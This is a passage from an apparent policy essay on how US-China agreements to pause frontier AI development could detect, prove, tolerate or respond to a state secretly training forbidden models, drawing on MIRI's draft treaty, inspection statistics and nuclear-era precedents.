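A secret defector would also use its model differently from Anthropic and OpenAI, which reported the cryptographic weaknesses so that people could protect themselves. A government that found the same weaknesses with a secret model could use them to read other countries' messages, but only while those countries did not know about the weaknesses. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can.

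Leaks might still expose a secret model. In late March 2026, weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, security researchers found nearly 3,000 of the company's unpublished files publicly accessible online, including a draft blog post about the model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* attributes the exposure to human error. But Anthropic had written the post because it was preparing to tell the public about Mythos. A secret government project would have no reason to write such a post, and would probably guard its files more carefully.

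People who know about a model may also talk. Rumours circulated for two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, about as long as the outside cryptographers had known of the results. One cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA, a widely used encryption method. Others falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA. The rumours correctly indicated a discovery but often misdescribed it. Talk about a secret training run could be just as unreliable, and could take years to surface, as it did with the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

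The remaining clue is how the model is used. If the state offered it to businesses or the public, outsiders could soon test it. If only a few intelligence officers used it, rivals might see only a run of unusually good hacking or research, which skilled people could also have produced. A state that had found a flaw in common encryption would also want to protect its own networks, and a sudden change of encryption across its ministries might once have revealed the discovery. Such a change has been weaker evidence since December 2026, because the NSA's warning gives every government an innocent reason to make one.

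## What proposed AI agreements and pledges would treat as proof of defection

An agreement to limit AI has to define what would count as proof of defection other than an admission, because a state that trains a forbidden model will probably not announce it. Proposals differ widely on whether the evidence could be a measurement, an inspector being turned away, an expert panel's verdict, a spy agency's judgement or a rival's new product. The United States and China have not had to choose, because they have not agreed on any limit that either could break.

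### A dialogue and a hotline, but no limit

American and Chinese officials held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The talks made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese side. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no similar statement.

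In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

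In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also outlines an American law with a speed limit that might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A foreign government would find compliance with this limit even harder to check than compliance with a cap on training, because a company using its own model for research looks from outside like one doing ordinary work.

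Chinese state media had objected to this mixture of safety talks and trade restrictions before Amodei proposed it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites a state-media article that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. This is commentary, not a negotiating position, but an American accusation of cheating would probably draw the same response. Some American critics are just as suspicious and expect Beijing to use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls, ChinaFile reports.

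Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected Xi's visit to Washington in September to produce little agreement on AI. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. That is roughly what happened, as the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

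Talks went ahead anyway. In early November, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reported that the two countries had held their first government-to-government AI dialogue, though they had already held talks in Geneva, and had turned it into a regular bilateral mechanism. A Brookings event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, covered how the two sides were putting the dialogue and the emergency channel into practice. A hotline could help a government ask about a suspicious event, but neither the hotline nor the dialogue prohibits anyone from training a model, so training one would not violate either.

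Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that these differ in maturity and need more testing. Dong (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar, had made a related case that August in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. These works show that experts in both countries can discuss verification in much the same terms, but the works do not commit either government to anything.

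### What would count as a breach

MIRI has written the most detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a run in writing before it began. Under the draft, anyone who broke these limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. After India's 1974 test, governments argued for years about whether the explosion was peaceful. MIRI's presumption would prevent a similar argument about a forbidden training run, because the run's purpose would no longer matter.

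Hardware alone could also prove a breach. Members would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored building. If inspectors found such a cluster anywhere else, they could establish a violation by counting the chips, without working out what the chips had computed.

A member with credible information could request a challenge inspection to look for such clusters. If an Executive Council ordered the inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and a refusal would be plain to everyone involved. But the council's initial members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory, and in the most important cases there might never be an order to refuse. Under the draft, both countries are also expected to run their own verification efforts, so what each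 believed about the other would still depend heavily on its spies.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, far more than the three or seven discussed in 1963. But if a satellite search left 1,000 suspicious buildings, five of them secret data centres, inspecting 20 at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of reaching any of the five.

In Daley's reference case, the United States and China could train what they liked as long as they declared large runs, so the breach would be an undeclared large run. A jointly governed secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Because a state could lawfully have declared the run, hiding it might be better evidence of bad intent than breaching a ban. The drawback is that the scheme would warn each side about the other's progress but do nothing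 to stop it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on sabotage instead of an agreement. They argue that states will deter one another from an aggressive bid to dominate AI by threatening to disable the project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage, and in the extreme case attack data centres with conventional weapons. A rival's leaders would act on their own beliefs about the project, and nobody else would have to accept their evidence.

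Jason Ross Arnold objects, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states may not see one another's progress clearly enough for deterrence to work. They could miss a real advance or attack because of an imaginary one. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, which may be true of today's companies but is less likely to be true of a secret military project. Covert sabotage may also fail to deter because faults interrupt large training runs so often that a victim might mistake it for an ordinary hardware failure. The sabotage would then delay the project without warning its owners to stop.

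AI companies' own safety policies include ways to match a rival's defection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a looser trigger, which allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

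OpenAI's clause depends on a public release, the closest equivalent to a nuclear test in any of these texts. A belief about a competitor's unreleased model could have been enough to trigger Anthropic's clause.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What other governments would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured threshold | MIRI's draft; Daley's reference case | Records from monitored chips | Reveals nothing about hidden chips |
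| A refused inspection | MIRI's draft | Who refused, and when | An innocent state may also have secrets |
| A panel's finding | A possible extension of Daley's expert panel | A conclusion and how sure the panel is | Both sides have to trust the panel |
| A national intelligence judgement | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Only what the accuser reveals | Easy to get wrong or to invent |
| A public release | OpenAI's 2025 framework | The model itself | A secret defector can avoid it |

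### Sanctions need an accepted finding

The Glenn Amendment worked quickly in 1998 because its trigger, a nuclear test, had obviously happened. An AI agreement could use an equally clear trigger for states that refuse to join. Under MIRI's draft, only members could own or operate AI chips in worrying quantities, so a state that stayed outside would lose access to them automatically. Nobody would have to show what that state was doing, because membership is public.

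Membership would not expose a secret defector, because it would have signed the agreement too. Automatic penalties could still apply to breaches that everyone can check, such as a missed deadline. MIRI's draft requires each member to update its register of chip clusters every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If a register arrived late, or inspectors found 500 chips in a building that was supposed to hold 600, other governments could respond without first agreeing on the state's intentions. Such penalties would have to be small, because an honest state will sometimes make mistakes. They would also do nothing about a cluster that was never registered.

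Under a certified trigger, a president or minister would decide whether a rival had complied. This went badly under the Pressler Amendment, when two American presidents certified year after year that Pakistan had no bomb while evidence to the contrary grew. An American president who wanted to keep an AI pause going would be similarly tempted to certify compliance, and one who wanted to end it could refuse without proof of a violation.

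The wording could make a certificate more honest. Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. A state can prove that it has trained a model by producing it, but nothing it produces can prove that it hasn't. It would therefore be better to ask a president to certify whether monitors visited every declared site that quarter, whether the records matched and which requests for access went unanswered. Asking a president to certify that China has trained no forbidden model would be unwise. A president could still misrepresent the facts about monitoring, but Congress could check them much more easily.

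A collective finding of defection by many governments is more credible than one government's certification, but the United States and China could each veto it in the UN Security Council or in the Executive Council proposed in MIRI's draft. Collective sanctions may therefore be a realistic threat against a third country, as the draft assumes, but not against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

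*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual deal. This threat needs no evidence of cheating, because it responds to an open refusal to make a deal. Once a deal exists, though, the same threat would have to deter secret breaches, which are hard to prove.

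Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American technology controls as at a crossroads between bargaining with China and strict enforcement. Either choice would reduce American leverage in a future pause. If the United States already withholds every chip it can, it has little left to take away when China cheats, as with Pakistan in 1998. If it trades the controls for commercial concessions, it can no longer offer to lift them as a reward for restraint. Thorbecke would keep AI safety out of the trade dispute, insisting that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". That would protect the talks from quarrels about tariffs, but it would also remove the most obvious means of enforcing any resulting agreement.

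The enforcement options in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. The more severe measures would need stronger evidence, because a government could withdraw a mistaken tariff but could not undo a mistaken strike on a data centre.

### The case for overlooking a breach, and the case against

Doubt might help a pause last. Monitors would produce false alarms, companies would miscount their chips, and a university would forget to register a cluster of 20 chips. If every irregularity became public, leaders would feel obliged to respond to each one. With some privacy, they could decide that an alarm was probably false or accept an explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1960s when underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders, and the test-ban treaty survived.

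A government that wanted time to negotiate would also benefit from ambiguity. It could privately ask its rival to close a suspicious site, and the rival could do so without admitting anything, as South Africa did when it abandoned the Kalahari test site in 1977.

Unlike an untested bomb, a secret model could be in daily use, for code-breaking, weapons design or research on the next model, and no single use would have to reveal it. Its owner could also test it as often as it liked without foreigners noticing. American tolerance of the Israeli bomb depended on a promise not to test, which was worth something because a test would probably have been visible. A promise not to use a model internally would be worth much less, since almost nobody outside could tell if the owner broke it.

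The harm from tolerating defection also grows with time. MIRI's paper estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A secret project moving at a tenth of the normal pace would cover that distance in five years. A government could overlook the project for a year and lose little, but it could lose its lead if it did so throughout a long pause.

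It might not be able to stay quiet anyway. A pause would cost AI companies a lot of money, so their executives would have strong reason to publicise a foreign breach. Under MIRI's draft, Washington and Beijing would also both receive everything the monitors collected, unfiltered. Each would know what the other had been told, so pretending not to have noticed a breach would be awkward.

The arguments against tolerance are stronger than those for it when a breach is still producing an advantage. A government could reasonably overlook a training run that went slightly over the limit, has ended and has an innocent explanation, but it would be reckless to overlook an unexplained site that is still running.

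### How a pause could end without an announcement

Pakistan had good reason to respond publicly to India's 1998 nuclear tests. A government that suspected a rival of a secret training run would have a harder choice. Resuming its own development openly would warn the rival and might force a negotiation, but it would also end the pause and lead others to ask for proof of the suspected run. Resuming in secret would avoid that demand and protect the government against falling behind, but the rival could not be warned or deterred by a response it didn't know about. In the formal models, a party shows restraint only as long as it expects to lose something by cheating.

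A leader might still prefer secrecy, because an agreement that officially remained in force would keep restraining third countries, and the rival might go on complying if the suspicion was wrong.

Suppose two states both comply at first. In each period, each has a 10 percent chance of receiving a private false alarm about the other, and it secretly resumes development if it does. The chance that both are still complying after ten periods is:

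(1 − 0.1)^(2 × 10) ≈ 12 percent

By then the pause has very probably ended, although neither state has announced anything and each believes it did not cheat first. Inspectors counting chips at declared sites might still find them all in place. A coldly rational government would ignore such weak alarms, but one that feared losing the race for good might not.

Suspicion can also be a pretext. President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" three months before his officials publicly accused China of a specific test. With AI, a government could skip the public accusation and show its own legislators a classified assessment. Thorbecke argues that the talks should aim to give each side enough visibility to stop suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". The new dialogue could serve that modest aim before anyone agrees on a limit.

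OpenAI's clause suggests a partial remedy. An agreement could let a state suspend its own restraint if it suspected a breach, provided that it gave notice and reasons, as a state leaving the NPT must, and named the conditions for ending the suspension. A state determined to cheat would ignore this rule, but a government reacting only to a suspected breach might prefer a lawful route, and the notice would give the accused state time to open the suspicious site.

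### Substitutes for an explosion

None of the proposals would produce a signal as clear as a nuclear test. Some would instead rely on acts that are easier to establish than the training run itself.

Declarations are the simplest of these. If states have to list every large run in advance, monitors only have to check whether a run they find is on the list. This works for chips already under observation, so its reliability depends on the first inventory. MIRI's draft gives members 120 days to bring their clusters into declared buildings. In that time, a state with 10,000 undeclared H100s could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent of peak speed, or 40 times the draft's limit. A pause would be especially easy to break at the start, and inspectors who arrived later would have to rely on logs.

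Refusing inspectors access could itself count as a breach, but whether it also indicates a secret model depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose 10 percent of suspected states are cheating and 80 percent of cheaters would turn inspectors away.

| Share of compliant states that also refuse | Chance that a state that refuses is cheating |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |

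If inspections expose military or commercial secrets, many compliant states will refuse them, so a refusal will prove very little. Governments that want refusals to be informative therefore have to design inspections that protect those secrets. Without that protection, they could still punish a refusal as a breach of a duty the state had accepted, but they should not mistake it for evidence of a forbidden model.

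Daley suggests that a panel of experts trusted by both sides test how well monitors could detect various kinds of evasion. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty. Governments could go further and let the panel assess real alarms. A published estimate of a 60 to 80 percent chance that a site was breaking the rules would give everyone the same starting point, which separate intelligence reports do not.

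A panel on AI would need a mandate to weigh the possible explanations against one another, which the panel on the 1979 flash lacked. It would also need Chinese and American members with access to the same evidence, which intelligence agencies may refuse to share.

Graduated responses would reduce the harm from mistakes. Daley mentions enhanced inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as possible steps. Unlike most mild penalties, extra inspection also improves the evidence. For example, an ambiguous alarm might leave a government 44 percent sure that a rival is cheating. If an inspection would catch 90 percent of cheats and wrongly implicate 2 percent of compliant states, a bad result would raise the probability of guilt to 97 percent, and a clean one would lower it to 7 percent.

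If the inspection were inconclusive, the state could switch off the disputed chips, as MIRI's draft requires when monitors cannot tell what the hardware is doing. The next step could be restricting market access, and the last could be resuming development after giving notice. The earlier steps are easy to reverse, but resuming development is not.

Speed is the main difficulty with any such sequence. If 10,000 H100s can pass MIRI's limit in about three days, a challenge inspection that took a week to approve and a day to begin would start after the model was finished. Daley therefore wants a rapid challenge process and continuous checks during training. But continuous checks would work only at known sites.

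### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley's main objection applies to all of these substitutes. The records that show whether a state complies could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. A rival could combine those details with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of electricity use. It could also store the data and analyse it again in a few years with better AI, which might reveal more.

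Daley describes a loop that follows from this:

1. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict what monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it complies.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

AI helps monitors find violations, but it also helps spies exploit the same records. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement less likely, so research on detection could partly defeat its own purpose.

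An article in Lawfare offers the best reply, which is to use "privacy-preserving" methods from cryptography. These let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. With them, the United States and China could check each other's compliance without learning anything else. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a single exchange reveals. He also calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify for itself what monitors collected, kept and passed on. But he notes that researchers have so far measured and reduced such leaks only in six narrow tasks, not across a whole system that a hostile government is trying to exploit. No protocol can restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, either.

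The cryptographic reply is convincing for chips that a state has declared, and it could greatly weaken the loop there. It helps little with undeclared chips, because a hidden data centre produces no proofs. To rule out a hidden data centre, a rival would have to investigate buildings, customs records, power stations and people, which is the kind of searching that most resembles espionage.

Both governments could find out how serious the problem is before negotiating over it. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks an equivalent group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises. The November paper, written by Chinese and Western researchers, also discusses research on verification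 that both countries could trust. A shared test of one data centre in each country would be a cheap first step.
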